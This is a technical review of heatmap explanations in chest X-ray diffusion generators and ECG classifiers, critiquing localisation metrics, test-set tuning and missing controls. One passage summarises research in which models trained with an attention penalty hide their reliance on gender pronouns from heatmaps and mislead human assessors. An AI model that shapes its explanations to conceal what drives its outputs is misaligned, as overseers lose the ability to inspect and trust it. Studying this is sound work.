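Dombrowski and colleagues start from the idea that inspecting a network's middle layers helps to interpret its predictions, but they measure interpretability only by localisation. Their conclusion that the frozen model's maps are "satisfactory indicators for the location of the disease" fits that evidence. Interpretability involves more than localisation, but they didn't change any weights to see whether the image changed, and no clinicians judged the maps or used them to make a decision.

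A map that misses the disease may still be faithful to the model. If the trained model takes the disease's location from the end marker, the word "atelectasis" may have little effect on the lung, and a map spread over the ribs would accurately reflect that. Removing the word's vector and checking whether the disease disappears from the image would test this.

The paper also makes a stronger claim about the cause, that models trained for high image quality have "no semantic understanding" of their text and produce images based on confounders. These are features that merely accompany a disease, such as a chest drain in a patient with a pneumothorax. The paper's evidence is that the maps for disease words fall on the ribs and spine. But no experiment identifies a confounder, and two of the paper's results count against the claim in this strong form. The classifier recognised the requested diseases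 about as well in the trained encoder's images as in the frozen encoder's, and the end marker's map located most of them.

The classifier may itself respond to drains, a confounder that would help explain its good score on the trained encoder's pneumothorax images. Counting the drains in those images and in real ones, then editing them out and running the classifier again, would test this.

Dombrowski and colleagues also suggest that good localisation is a reasonable sign of good generation. They note that the trained encoder's images beat the frozen encoder's only on pneumothorax and oedema, the two findings where the trained encoder's maps showed some promise. Oedema doesn't fit well, because the frozen encoder's maps for it were far better (CNR 1.36 against 0.09), yet the classifier scored the frozen encoder's oedema images lower (84.1% against 85.9%).

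### Whether the trade-off has held up

Nützel and colleagues say in an appendix that they can confirm the trade-off. Their frozen medical encoder, CXR-BERT, had a CNR of 0.84 in that appendix (1.21 in their main results) and an FID of 83.8, while the trained encoder had a CNR of 0.13 and an FID of 61.9. However, they copied the trained encoder's figures from the earlier paper, which shares two authors with theirs, so this is not an independent replication.

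The copied figures also come from Stable Diffusion v2, while Nützel and colleagues used version 1.5. Their rerun of the frozen standard encoder had an X-ray-specific FID of 14.5, compared with 10.1 in the original. This 4.4-point difference between two similar setups is larger than the original 2.4-point gap between the trained and frozen encoders.

Their new evidence comes from comparing two frozen encoders. CXR-BERT gave better maps than the standard encoder, with a CNR of 0.84 against 0.72, but a worse X-ray-specific FID, at 18.0 against 14.5. Better maps again came with worse images, although here neither encoder changed during the training on X-rays. In one example, they adapted the standard encoder by training only a small set of added weights, and its maps followed the ribcage, much like those of the fully trained encoder. Using only the coarsest layers made these maps look better,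 which they attribute to the low resolution rather than to any real link between word and region.

*Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes a chest X-ray model with diffuse attention maps, which spread over the entire image until further training focused them.

Other recent work has improved the images without checking the maps. In the benchmark by Dutt and colleagues, several newer generators had far better FIDs than Stable Diffusion v2, but the tests cover realism, privacy and usefulness as training data, not localisation. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes RadiT, the model that now produces the most realistic X-rays. It has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about a million images.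 Its FID was 4.25 on the paper's own test images, and three clinical experts did little better than chance at telling its X-rays from real ones. RadiT receives no report text. It adds up 19 items of information, such as age, view and the presence of each finding, into a single vector, so there are no words to draw cross-attention maps for.

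## Locating disease in real chest X-rays with diffusion models

Dombrowski and colleagues scored their heatmaps on real X-rays, although their models are designed to generate new ones. Two other groups have turned this procedure into a method for finding disease. Vilouras and colleagues used a published chest X-ray generator without changing it, while Nützel and colleagues trained their own. Both groups report that, on average, their maps overlap with radiologists' boxes at least as much as maps from models built to match images with text. But part of this overlap doesn't depend on the patient, because a generator that never receives the patient's X-ray also produces maps that fit the boxes fairly well.

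### Running a generator on an existing X-ray

To get attention maps for an existing X-ray, the software has to give the U-Net a noisy version of that X-ray at each step instead of a partly generated image.

Vilouras and colleagues do this with DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards. The software compresses the X-ray and then repeats three operations 300 times:

1. The U-Net estimates the noise in the current version of the image, with an empty prompt.
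2. The U-Net runs again on the same version, with the report sentence as the prompt. The software saves the cross-attention weights from this run and discards its noise estimate.
3. The software uses the first estimate to calculate the clean image, then mixes image and noise again in the proportions of the next, noisier level.

Suppose one position has the value 1.0 at a noise level that mixes 0.8 parts image with 0.6 parts noise, and the network estimates the noise as 0.5. The clean value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.875. If the next level mixes 0.6 parts image with 0.8 parts noise, the new value is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.925. Real steps between levels are much smaller. No random noise enters the calculation, so the same X-ray always produces the same sequence. But the network's noise estimates are imperfect, and their errors build up from step to step. Vilouras and colleagues leave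 out the usual amplification of the text's influence because it would make these errors larger.

At each step, Nützel and colleagues add fresh random noise to the original X-ray in the amount set for that step, run the U-Net with the sentence and record the weights. Unlike in the chain, nothing carries over to the next step, so errors can't build up. In their tests on ChestXRay14, a separate X-ray dataset, the scores stopped improving noticeably after about five steps.

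Both methods discard the image estimate that the U-Net computes from the sentence, so there is no picture or diagnosis for the map to explain. The map shows only where the tokens received weight. Vilouras and colleagues' method could be used to test the map's faithfulness, because it estimates the noise with and without the sentence at every step. The difference between the two estimates shows where the sentence changed the model's output. If the attention map were bright where the estimates barely differed, it would be a poor guide to the sentence's effect. This test would need no extra runs of the network, but neither group reports it.

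### How the settings shape the map

Vilouras and colleagues used a generator trained on 368,960 images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from one hospital. Its text encoder was CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on captioned pictures from the internet. For each token, they kept the weights from 4 of the 11 cross-attention layers (the third, fourth, sixth and seventh) at steps 120 to 180 of 300, which is about 7% of the available maps. They rescaled each map, averaged over all tokens except the padding, and blurred the result slightly. They then used Otsu's method to find the cutoff that best separates bright values from dim ones, and set the dim values to zero.

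They tested these choices one by one in shorter runs of 100 steps. The last row shows the final version.

| Layers | Steps | Dim values removed | CNR | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | All 100 | No | 0.68 | 15.7 |
| All 11 | 40 to 60 | No | 0.71 | 16.5 |
| 3 to 8 | All 100 | No | 0.75 | 16.6 |
| 3 to 8 | 40 to 60 | No | 0.78 | 17.0 |
| 3 to 8 | 40 to 60 | Yes | 0.75 | 20.4 |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 120 to 180 of 300 | Yes | 0.84 | 22.8 |

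The mIoU rose by 7.1 points although the model, the X-rays and the sentences stayed the same. Removing the dim values raised it more than any other single change, but lowered the CNR. Faint background enlarges the mask at the lowest threshold, so deleting it raises the mIoU even if the bright area does not move.

The choice of tokens mattered more. On the 694 phrases that contain the name of the disease, the average CNR was 0.76 for the maps of all tokens and 0.31 for the maps of the disease name alone. CLIP splits most disease names into fragments, which can't fully explain the gap, because "pneumonia", the one name it keeps whole, scored 0.05 alone and 0.93 with the full phrase. Vilouras and colleagues suggest that the other words, such as "right", "left" and "severe", help to locate the disease. If they are right, much of the full-phrase map for pneumonia comes from the words around the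 disease name.

They judged the result against BioViL-T, the successor to BioViL, which Boecking and colleagues released alongside MS-CXR. BioViL is trained to give an X-ray and its report similar vectors, and its heatmap shows how similar each image region's vector is to the phrase's vector. BioViL-T was also trained on pairs of earlier and later X-rays of the same patient.

| Average over eight findings | Diffusion model | BioViL-T |
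|---|---|---|
| mIoU (%) | 22.8 | 21.9 |
| Pixel AUC-ROC (%) | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| Signed CNR | 0.84 | 1.33 |

The diffusion model's lead in mIoU comes almost entirely from two findings, enlarged hearts (37.4% against 23.5%) and oedema (30.5% against 19.0%). Both are large abnormalities in predictable places, and the diffusion model tends to highlight large areas. It was at least 5 points behind on pneumonia, consolidation and pneumothorax. BioViL-T had the higher signed CNR on all eight findings.

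The lead of 0.9 points is also small compared with the 7.1 points that came from the settings. Vilouras and colleagues justify those settings with tests on MS-CXR, the same data on which they report the final scores, and they name no separate validation set. They say they did not search exhaustively, and the choice of middle layers and steps has a sensible rationale, so tuning on the test data may have had only a modest effect. But even a modest effect would make a lead this small unreliable.

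Research on photographs shows that such tuning can be misleading. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) re-examined six methods that locate objects using classifiers trained without bounding boxes. Papers had reported large gains over the oldest method, for example from 49.4% to 62.3% on bird photographs. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of labelled images for choosing its settings and kept the test images separate. The five newer methods then scored between 1.1 points below and 0.2 points above the oldest. They argue that choosing settings by looking at test boxes is a hidden form of training on boxes.

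*Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models*, a later paper from the same group, applied nearly the same method to VinDr-CXR, a dataset from a different hospital system. The unchanged diffusion model reached an mIoU of 11.8% and a CNR of 0.97, compared with 14.9% and 1.62 for BioViL-T, so it no longer led in mIoU. This doesn't prove that tuning produced the earlier lead, since VinDr-CXR has no reports and the researchers built its phrases from the boxes. But it leaves no good reason to think that the unchanged diffusion model locates disease better than BioViL-T.

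### A text encoder that knows radiology

Nützel and colleagues also kept the text encoder frozen, but they replaced CLIP with CXR-BERT, the radiology encoder from BioViL, and averaged the maps over all layers and steps.

| Average on MS-CXR | mIoU (%) | CNR |
|---|---|---|
| BioViL-L (BioViL with extra training to match words to regions) | 28 | 1.14 |
| Diffusion model with frozen CLIP | 41 | 0.72 |
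| Diffusion model with frozen CXR-BERT | 54 | 1.21 |
| The same, with Bimodal Bias Merging | 53 | 1.26 |

Nützel and colleagues conclude that generative models nearly double the mIoU of the best existing methods. The scores are not directly comparable, because the BioViL-L figure comes from Boecking and colleagues, who average mIoU over five thresholds, while Nützel and colleagues use a single mask.

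For example, suppose a radiologist's box covers 100 pixels, where the map's value is 0.8. The value is 0.25 in another 300 pixels and 0.05 in the rest. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2, the mask covers 400 pixels and the overlap is 25%. At 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the mask covers exactly the box and the overlap is 100%. The average over the five thresholds is 70%. A procedure that makes a single mask with a threshold between 0.25 and 0.8 gives 100% for the same map.

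The published results fit this explanation. The frozen-CLIP models of Nützel and colleagues and of Vilouras and colleagues have almost the same absolute CNR when every finding counts equally (0.94 and 0.92), but their mIoU scores are 42% and 23%. BioViL's mIoU also varies. It is 22.0% in Boecking and colleagues' main text, 21.5% in Vilouras and colleagues' tests and 26.6% in Nützel and colleagues' table. These differences make mIoU unsuitable for ranking methods across these papers.

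The CNR needs no threshold, so it is the better basis for comparison, but the table's summary row again mixes two kinds of average. Nützel and colleagues weight their own average by the number of cases, while the BioViL-L average gives every finding the same weight. With equal weights throughout, the CNR is 1.41 for the diffusion model with CXR-BERT and 1.14 for BioViL-L. That improvement of about 24% is larger than the table suggests but far short of a doubling.

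The cleanest evidence for the new encoder, CXR-BERT, is its comparison with frozen CLIP, because both used the same procedure for making masks. CXR-BERT raised the mIoU from 41% to 54% and the CNR from 0.72 to 1.21. Radiology training alone does not explain the improvement, since two other encoders trained on medical text and X-rays, CXR-CLIP and Med-KEBERT, gave worse maps than general-purpose CLIP in the same experiments. Nützel and colleagues suspect that CXR-BERT benefited from training that matched single words to image regions, but they did not test this separately.

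The objection about tuning also applies less to their settings, since they optimised the number of steps and similar choices on ChestXRay14. The exception is the comparison of formulas for Bimodal Bias Merging, which lists results for the eight findings of MS-CXR, so they appear to have run it on the test data.

Bimodal Bias Merging combines the ordinary map with two others. The first is the start marker's map on the patient's X-ray, which they call the image bias. The second, the text bias, comes from a run that starts from pure noise and receives only the phrase. Multiplying these two as matrices gives a smooth map of likely locations. The software then measures how similar the two biases are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses that similarity, s, to blend the maps. If A is the ordinary map and B is the map of likely locations, their formula simplifies to:

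(1 − s)A + sB + s(1 − s)AB

At a spot where A is 0.2, B is 0.8 and s is 0.3, the result is 0.14 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.41. The spot becomes twice as bright because it lies where the model predicts disease is likely. On average this improves the CNR slightly. The largest gain, from 1.37 to 1.54, is on enlarged hearts, whose position varies least. If a patient's disease were in an unusual place, the formula would shift the map towards the usual location. The formula therefore makes the map better at estimating where disease is, but less faithful to what the model found in the individual patient.

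### Maps made without the patient's X-ray

The text bias raises the question of how well a map can score without the patient's X-ray. To test this, Nützel and colleagues had the model generate its own X-ray from the phrase, then scored the attention maps from that generation against the box on the patient's real X-ray. The table gives the results for CXR-BERT, with the AUC-ROC for CLIP in the last column.

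| What the model received | AUC-ROC (%) | CNR | Top-1 (%) | AUC-ROC with CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only, without amplifying the text | 59.0 | 0.23 | 7 | 63.0 |
| Phrase only, with the text amplified | 75.3 | 0.77 | 42 | 66.1 |
| Phrase, plus the X-ray at the first step only | 80.6 | 0.99 | 40 | 66.1 |
| Phrase, plus the X-ray at every step | 86.6 | 1.23 | 65 | 74.1 |

A model can score fairly well on MS-CXR without the patient's X-ray. Maps made without it score 75.3%, compared with 86.6% for the full method and 74.1% for the CLIP model that did receive the X-ray. Since chance is 50%, these maps achieve about 69% of the full method's gain over chance.

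One reason is that diseases usually appear in the same places. An enlarged heart does, and so does free fluid, which sinks to the base of the lungs when the patient is upright. X-rays are also framed in much the same way, so the same position in two images shows roughly the same part of the body.

The other reason is that the report phrase usually gives the location. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning* used software to search the 1,160 phrases in its copy of MS-CXR for locations and found a usable one in 1,043, counting "cardiomegaly" as a reference to the heart. Reducing each phrase to a location and a disease name barely changed the average CNR of the models tested, and slightly improved most of the unchanged diffusion model's scores. If the maps for "right" and "lower" are like those of Nützel and colleagues, the average is brightest at the lower right, where the phrase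 already directs the clinician, whether or not the patient has a consolidation there.

Supplying the patient's X-ray at every step still helps, raising the AUC-ROC from 75.3% to 86.6% and the share of cases in which the brightest pixel falls inside the box from 42% to 65%. But some of this gain may come from the patient's anatomy rather than the disease. Supplying the X-ray only at the first step, when noise hides almost everything except the coarse pattern of light and dark, raises the AUC-ROC to 80.6%. That pattern may be enough to show the size and position of the lungs, which would help to locate "lower right" correctly in a healthy person too.

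The phrase may also shape the start marker's map, which located disease well on its own. BioViL's training matched the vector of CXR-BERT's start marker directly to the X-ray, which would explain why this map succeeds while the map of CLIP's start marker missed atelectasis in Dombrowski and colleagues' model. Giving the model an unrelated phrase and checking whether the start marker's map moves would show whether the phrase affects it.

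### Three controls

Three simple tests would separate these explanations. Each uses the box on the original patient's X-ray for scoring.

The first is a fixed map that involves no model. For each finding, a researcher averages the boxes from other patients and uses the result for everyone. A stricter version averages separately for each combination of finding and location, such as "right lower" consolidation. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning* has already produced material that could be used for this, turning 1,000 annotated X-rays into smooth blobs for 27 locations to use in training. Choe and colleagues included a control of this kind for photographs. A blob in the centre of every picture scored 52.3%, only 11.5 points below the oldest real method, which scored 63.8%.

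In the second test, the researcher keeps the phrase but gives the model another patient's X-ray. In the third, the researcher keeps the original X-ray but changes "right" to "left" in the phrase.

| If the map reflects... | Fixed average map | Another patient's X-ray | "Right" changed to "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the disease's usual place | Scores about as well | Little change | Little change |
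| the location words | Scores about as well, if made for each location | Little change | Map moves to the other lung |
| conspicuous areas, whatever the phrase | Scores worse | Score drops | Little change |
| the finding described, in this patient | Scores worse | Score drops | Map becomes weak |

The last entry requires the original weights because, after rescaling, even a phrase about a disease the patient doesn't have would produce a bright area.

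*That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier tests of this kind on GLoRIA, a model that was trained to match X-rays with reports and gives each word attention weights over the image. Its maps had a seemingly reasonable AUC-ROC of 69%, but swapping "left" and "right" hardly changed the score, and neither did replacing the sentence with one from another patient's report. Only replacing the boxes with other patients' boxes clearly lowered it. GLoRIA's maps thus depended mainly on the image and very little on the text. The diffusion maps could have the opposite weakness, since the phrase alone produces much of their score. McInerney and colleagues' boxes mark whole anatomical regions, which are often much larger than the disease, so their test could miss small shifts in the maps.

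*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose the replacement image. The study tested models that answer questions about X-rays, replacing each X-ray once with one from a patient with the same status for the finding and once with one from a patient with the opposite status. Four systems changed 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the status changed, but also 18% to 26% when it stayed the same. Only the difference between the two rates shows that a system responds to the finding rather than to any change of image.

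A useful test of a heatmap would use two other patients, one with the same finding in a different place and one without it. If the map for "pleural effusion" moved to the first patient's effusion and faded for the second patient, it would be responding to the fluid. The second patient has to come from outside MS-CXR, because MS-CXR includes only findings that are present. Lotfinia and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model that received no image but still correctly answered 91.8% of yes-or-no questions on MS-CXR cases, mostly by saying yes.

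Neither group working with diffusion models reports a control using a fixed map, another patient's X-ray or a phrase that names the wrong side. Nützel and colleagues come closest with their phrase-only runs. All three controls could be run with existing models and data, so their absence is the biggest gap in the evidence for these maps.

### Pneumothorax

Pneumothorax, the one dark finding in MS-CXR, is the hardest test for the maps. Vilouras and colleagues' maps had a pixel AUC-ROC of 49.5%, no better than guessing, while BioViL-T reached 70.1%. The unchanged diffusion model had a signed CNR of −0.08 in that paper and −0.07 over 204 cases in the group's later one. On VinDr-CXR the CNR was 0.28, but that came from only eight cases, with a confidence interval of −0.19 to 0.92.

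CXR-BERT helped less with this disease than with the others. Nützel and colleagues report a CNR of 0.45, against 1.35 or more for every other finding. Because this is the absolute CNR, even 0.45 may overstate how well the maps locate the disease. Bimodal Bias Merging reduced it to 0.28. Nützel and colleagues conclude that the model did not learn the disease properly, perhaps because its shape and position vary so much or because the reports describe it too briefly.

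Using the whole phrase also gave worse maps than using the disease name alone. In Vilouras and colleagues' tests, the disease name had a CNR of 0.25 and all tokens together had −0.11, whereas all tokens did better for the other findings. Nützel and colleagues got 0.71 with their predecessors' rule, which prefers the disease name, and 0.55 with all meaningful words. A likely reason is that words such as "right" highlight a whole side of the chest, most of which is healthy when the air forms a thin rim at the edge. The rim may also be narrower than one square of the 16 by 16 grid.

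A map that fails to locate a disease could still be faithful if the model doesn't recognise the disease, and there is evidence that it doesn't. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning* also used the unchanged generator as a classifier. After noise is added to an X-ray, the U-Net estimates that noise twice, once with the prompt "pneumothorax" and once with "No acute cardiopulmonary process". The prompt that gives the smaller error is the diagnosis. On a balanced set of patients with pneumothorax and patients with no findings, this method had an AUC-ROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, which the rescaled heatmap doesn't show.

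## Training maps to highlight the right region

Developers can also correct misplaced heatmaps during training by penalizing attention that falls outside a chosen region. Two systems from 2026, one for chest X-rays and one for ECGs, use this supervised attention, and both produce much better-placed maps. However, a better-placed map is a better explanation only if the model's output depends on the highlighted region, and there is much less evidence for that.

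### Teaching location words where to point

The group that had used an unmodified X-ray generator to locate disease later tried to fix the generator's maps. *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* reports that the standard model's attention leaks, meaning the weights for a phrase spread over unrelated parts of the image. Shortening the report sentence to a location and a disease, such as "bibasilar atelectasis", did not stop the leakage.

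Training on boxes drawn around disease would be the obvious remedy, but few chest X-rays come with both boxes and reports. The researchers used the location words in the reports instead:

1. RadGraph-XL, a language model that labels medical terms, picked out the anatomical terms in each report sentence. Fixed rules reduced them to 27 locations, such as "left apical" and "bilateral lower". This gave 6,480 training examples, each with one of the eight findings in MS-CXR.
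2. For each location, the software averaged the boxes that mark that part of the body in 1,000 annotated X-rays.
3. It turned the average box into a bell-shaped blob (a two-dimensional Gaussian), brightest in the middle. The standard deviation is a sixth of the box's width or height, so a zone 180 pixels wide gets a standard deviation of 30 pixels.
4. Training adjusted the vectors of the location words until the attention, averaged over the words of the prompt, came close to a target based on the blob.

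Inside the blob's area, the target is the model's own attention plus a tenth of the blob's height, and outside it the target is zero. Suppose the average attention weight is 0.3 at two positions, one inside the area, where the blob's height is 0.8, and one outside. The targets are then 0.38 and 0. The first loss term, 1 minus the cosine similarity between attention and target, is 0.29. If the outside weight drops to 0.1, this term falls to 0.05.

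The second loss term penalises overlap between the maps of different words, which is odd because "lower" and "atelectasis" describe the same spot. Removing the term slightly raised the average scores, but most of the gain came from pneumothorax, and most other findings got slightly worse.

The U-Net, the text encoder and the vectors of the disease words stayed frozen, and training took about three hours on one graphics card.

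This procedure does not use the position of a patient's disease. Two patients whose reports mention a right lower consolidation get the same blob, apart from small random shifts, even if one has the disease near the heart and the other near the ribs. The only part of the target that depends on the patient is the attention the model already had inside the zone. The training can therefore teach the model where "right lower" is, but not what a consolidation looks like.

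### Better scores on two datasets

The researchers tested the tuned generator on the 1,043 MS-CXR phrases with a usable location and on 443 cases from VinDr-CXR.

| Average over findings | BioViL-T | Unmodified generator | Tuned generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CXR, CNR | 1.37 | 0.93 | 1.37 |
| MS-CXR, mIoU (%) | 21.4 | 22.0 | 29.5 |
| VinDr-CXR, CNR | 1.62 | 0.97 | 1.80 |
| VinDr-CXR, mIoU (%) | 14.9 | 11.8 | 20.5 |

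Tuning clearly improved the generator's maps. On MS-CXR, the tuned maps had a higher mIoU than those of BioViL-T, a model built to match X-rays with text, but the same CNR. BioViL-T still had a clearly higher CNR on pleural effusion (1.75 against 1.22) and consolidation (1.89 against 1.38).

The largest gain was on pneumothorax, where the CNR rose from −0.07 to 1.38. This gain is suspicious because neither the vector for "pneumothorax" nor the U-Net changed, and the U-Net was barely better than chance at distinguishing patients with a pneumothorax from patients without one. The maps now probably highlight the top of the lung in response to words such as "apical", and air from a pneumothorax often collects there.

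The VinDr-CXR result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers wrote its prompts from the expert boxes. They gave each box the location name of the nearest of the 27 blobs, measuring distance as the sum of the squared differences between their centre coordinates and standard deviations. For example, a box centred at (160, 340) with standard deviations of 25 and 20 pixels has a distance of 100 + 100 + 25 + 100 = 325 from a "right lower" blob centred at (150, 350) with standard deviations of 30 and 30. If every other blob is farther away, the prompt becomes "right lower consolidation". The tuned generator had learned to highlight that blob when given those words. BioViL-T received the same prompts but had no training on the blobs.

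The paper scores a blob drawn from the true box, which reaches a CNR of 2.11 and an mIoU of 67.6% on MS-CXR. These scores are an upper limit for a blob. The paper doesn't score the blob for the named place, although this fixed-map control would be easy to run because the blobs already exist.

### Radiologists' ratings and a classification test

Two radiologists, with four and three years of experience, rated the tuned generator's maps from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The paper reports a sample of 50 image-text pairs for each of the eight findings, although MS-CXR has only 46 pairs for oedema. The average ratings were 3.27 and 3.22, where 3 meant that a map partly matched the relevant region but also highlighted a substantial irrelevant area.

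The ratings correlated with CNR (0.60 and 0.54 for the two radiologists) and less strongly with mIoU (0.46 and 0.43). The radiologists also rated BioViL-T's maps, and the tuned generator's ratings tended to be higher in cases where it had a bigger lead in CNR. These results support CNR and mIoU as measures of plausibility. But the study gives no average rating for BioViL-T, so it doesn't establish that the radiologists preferred the tuned maps. They also didn't use the tuned maps to make diagnoses.

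The classification experiment comes closer to testing whether a map matters. The researchers again used the frozen generator to classify pneumothorax by comparing its noise errors under two prompts, but this time they multiplied the errors by the heatmaps, so errors in bright areas counted most. The map therefore affects the answer by design.

They then split the cases by how well the maps overlapped the radiologists' boxes. With the tuned maps, the AUC-ROC was 0.594 in the half with better overlap and 0.474 in the other half, a statistically significant difference. Without any heatmap it was 0.52, so weighting by the maps helped in one half and hurt in the other. A large pneumothorax is probably both easier to overlap and easier to detect, which alone could explain the difference. For patients with the disease, the software made the heatmap from a phrase naming the disease's true location,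 which a doctor would not have before the diagnosis. The paper describes the system as by no means ready for clinical use.

McInerney and colleagues had earlier tried direct supervision on GLoRIA, whose maps hardly responded to swapping "left" and "right". They retrained the model and then fine-tuned its attention on only 30 examples with boxes. The AUC-ROC rose from 55.8% to 63.9%, and this variant responded more to the swap than any of their others. However, the radiologist who rated 50 cases gave the highest ratings for intuitiveness to another variant, which could leave an image unhighlighted. The fine-tuned model also learned the flaws of its labels. In one example, it highlighted almost the whole of a large box around the left lung and ignored the small area that mattered.

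### Training an ECG model on clinical rules

ECG datasets rarely mark the part of the recording that supports a diagnosis, but cardiology has written criteria for many diagnoses. *IECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses these criteria to produce training targets automatically. IECG is a diagnostic model, not a generator. It splits each of the twelve leads into 100 tokens, each covering a tenth of a second, and a transformer passes information from these 1,200 tokens to a class token. Because each lead has its own tokens, IECG's heatmap can distinguish between leads, which ECGTwin's probably can't.

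The software builds the training target for each recording by first using a separate network to mark the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves. It then applies fixed rules to flag abnormalities, such as a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds or a PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex) longer than 200 milliseconds. If a P wave is missing, as in atrial fibrillation, the software flags the stretch where it should have been.

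Some rules need a correction for heart rate. The QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, shortens as the heart speeds up, so the software divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. With a QT interval of 0.40 seconds and beats 0.64 seconds apart, the corrected value is 0.40/√0.64 = 0.50 seconds, which exceeds the limit of 0.44, so the software flags it. At one beat per second, the corrected value would be 0.40 and the software would not flag it.

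Finally, the software keeps only the flags that fit the diagnoses in the patient's report. It looks up each diagnosis in a database of criteria. For first-degree atrioventricular block, for example, it keeps a flag for a long PR interval and drops one for an unrelated ST change. The lookup failed for 80% of the diagnoses in the training data, often because the report already described a criterion, such as "prolonged PR interval". In those cases, the software uses the words of the diagnosis, keeping flags on P waves for "atrial" and flags on the ST segment and T wave for "infarction".

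The accuracy of the targets depends on the rules used to make them. The published table sets the threshold for ST depression at 0.5 millivolts, ten times the usual clinical threshold of 0.05. This may be a misprint, but a model trained on such a rule would learn to overlook most ST depression.

During training, a loss term pulls IECG's attention towards the flagged tokens. If 30 tokens are flagged, each has a target weight of 1/30 and the rest have a target of zero. Nguyen and colleagues apply the term to attention rollout, which combines the weights of all the layers, and in a second version only to the last layer. Two further terms train the model to match recordings with their reports and to write the reports. After training, IECG can produce a map without the rules or a report.

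### Localisation scores

The localisation test used 190 recordings in which two cardiologists had marked the abnormal parts. The measure was AUC-ROC, as for the X-ray maps.

IECG with rollout scored 75.6%, and ECGAD, a model designed for localisation, scored 71.6%. Six general ECG models without attention supervision scored between 50% and 61%, with three at 50%, the level of guessing. IECG scored 61.3% without the attention term. Diagnostic training alone therefore does little to make a model's attention match a cardiologist's marks.

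Without the transformer, the rules that supplied IECG's training targets reached 70.1%, 5.4 points below IECG. This suggests that IECG learned something beyond the rules, but part of its lead may come from the form of its output. The rules give a yes-or-no mask, while IECG gives graded values, and ranking those values well within the highlighted area raises the AUC-ROC.

IECG also produces one map for all of a patient's diagnoses. In a recording with both a bundle branch block and a first-degree atrioventricular block, it highlighted the wide QRS complexes and the long PR intervals, so a reader would have to know which feature belongs to which diagnosis. The cardiologists had marked only the QRS complexes, so the highlighted PR intervals counted as errors, although they define the atrioventricular block.

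### When the map moves and the answer stays

Attention supervision raised IECG's localisation from 61.3% to 75.6% but barely changed its classification scores. AUC-ROC fell from 89.4% to 89.1% on the localisation test set and from 92.1% to 92.0% on the full PTB-XL test set. A supplement gives slightly higher scores for the unsupervised version, 90.9% and 92.4%, which would make the loss on the localisation test set nearly two points. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a favourable trade-off. A sceptic would say that if the attention weights can change this much without affecting the diagnosis, the diagnosis may not depend on them.

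Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that training can remove the words a model relies on from its attention heatmap. They trained text classifiers with a penalty of −log(1 − w), which rises with w, the total attention weight on a list of forbidden words. One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, which the researchers had labelled by pronouns alone. With the pronouns removed, the language model BERT was 72.8% accurate. With the pronouns and the penalty, the largest share of attention that any head gave the pronouns fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, but BERT was 99.9% accurate, so it still relied on the pronouns.

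Pruthi and colleagues found that simpler models got around the penalty in two ways. A recurrent network passed information from the forbidden words to neighbouring words before the attention layer. A model that couldn't do this made the forbidden words' vectors longer, which offset their small weights. The changed heatmaps also misled three participants who assessed a classifier that separated surgeons from other physicians and relied partly on gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of its predictions when they saw the original maps, and none when they saw the changed ones.

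IECG's loss term works in much the same way, though nobody suggests its developers intended to deceive anyone. The model could satisfy it while relying on other parts of the recording. Supervising the rollout makes the first workaround harder, because rollout tracks how information passes between positions in every layer. The second is still possible because rollout leaves out the value vectors.

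The same pattern appears in X-ray classifiers. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained four networks on VinDr-CXR with a penalty for GradCAM heatmaps that fall outside the radiologists' boxes. The share of the heatmap inside the boxes rose from 5–14% to 40–63%. Classification F1 went from 0.690 to 0.692 in one network and changed by −0.014 to +0.037 in the others. They caution that better alignment does not by itself show that the highlighted region caused the answer.

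If supervising the maps makes models use the right evidence, those models should cope better when a misleading shortcut stops working. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on pneumonia in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In their training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken from one direction, and in the test data 90% had them taken from the other. An ordinary classifier learned to rely on the direction and scored an AUC-ROC of 0.20, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

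A version trained with a penalty on heatmaps outside the expert's region had the best overlap (0.17 against 0.10) but an AUC-ROC of 0.49. The version with the highest AUC-ROC, 0.68, had an overlap of 0.08, slightly below the ordinary classifier's. In a similar test on enlarged hearts, the same two methods improved both the maps and the accuracy. Better maps sometimes accompany better use of the evidence, but they are not a reliable sign of it.

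However, unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignores its attention, because the model may have switched to other evidence that is equally good. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards heatmap values inside an expert's outline and penalises those outside it. The researchers tested it on breast ultrasound, two sets of photographs and agents that play a video game. They measured separately how well the maps matched the outlines and how much the highlighted regions influenced the decision. They report that influence rose by more than 35% compared with an earlier kind of supervision, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

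A control in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also suggests that attention is connected to the model's answer. Scrambling the heatmaps before comparing them with the experts' marks made both the classification and the maps worse. If attention and the answer were unconnected, the scrambling should have done little harm, although it may simply have disrupted training.

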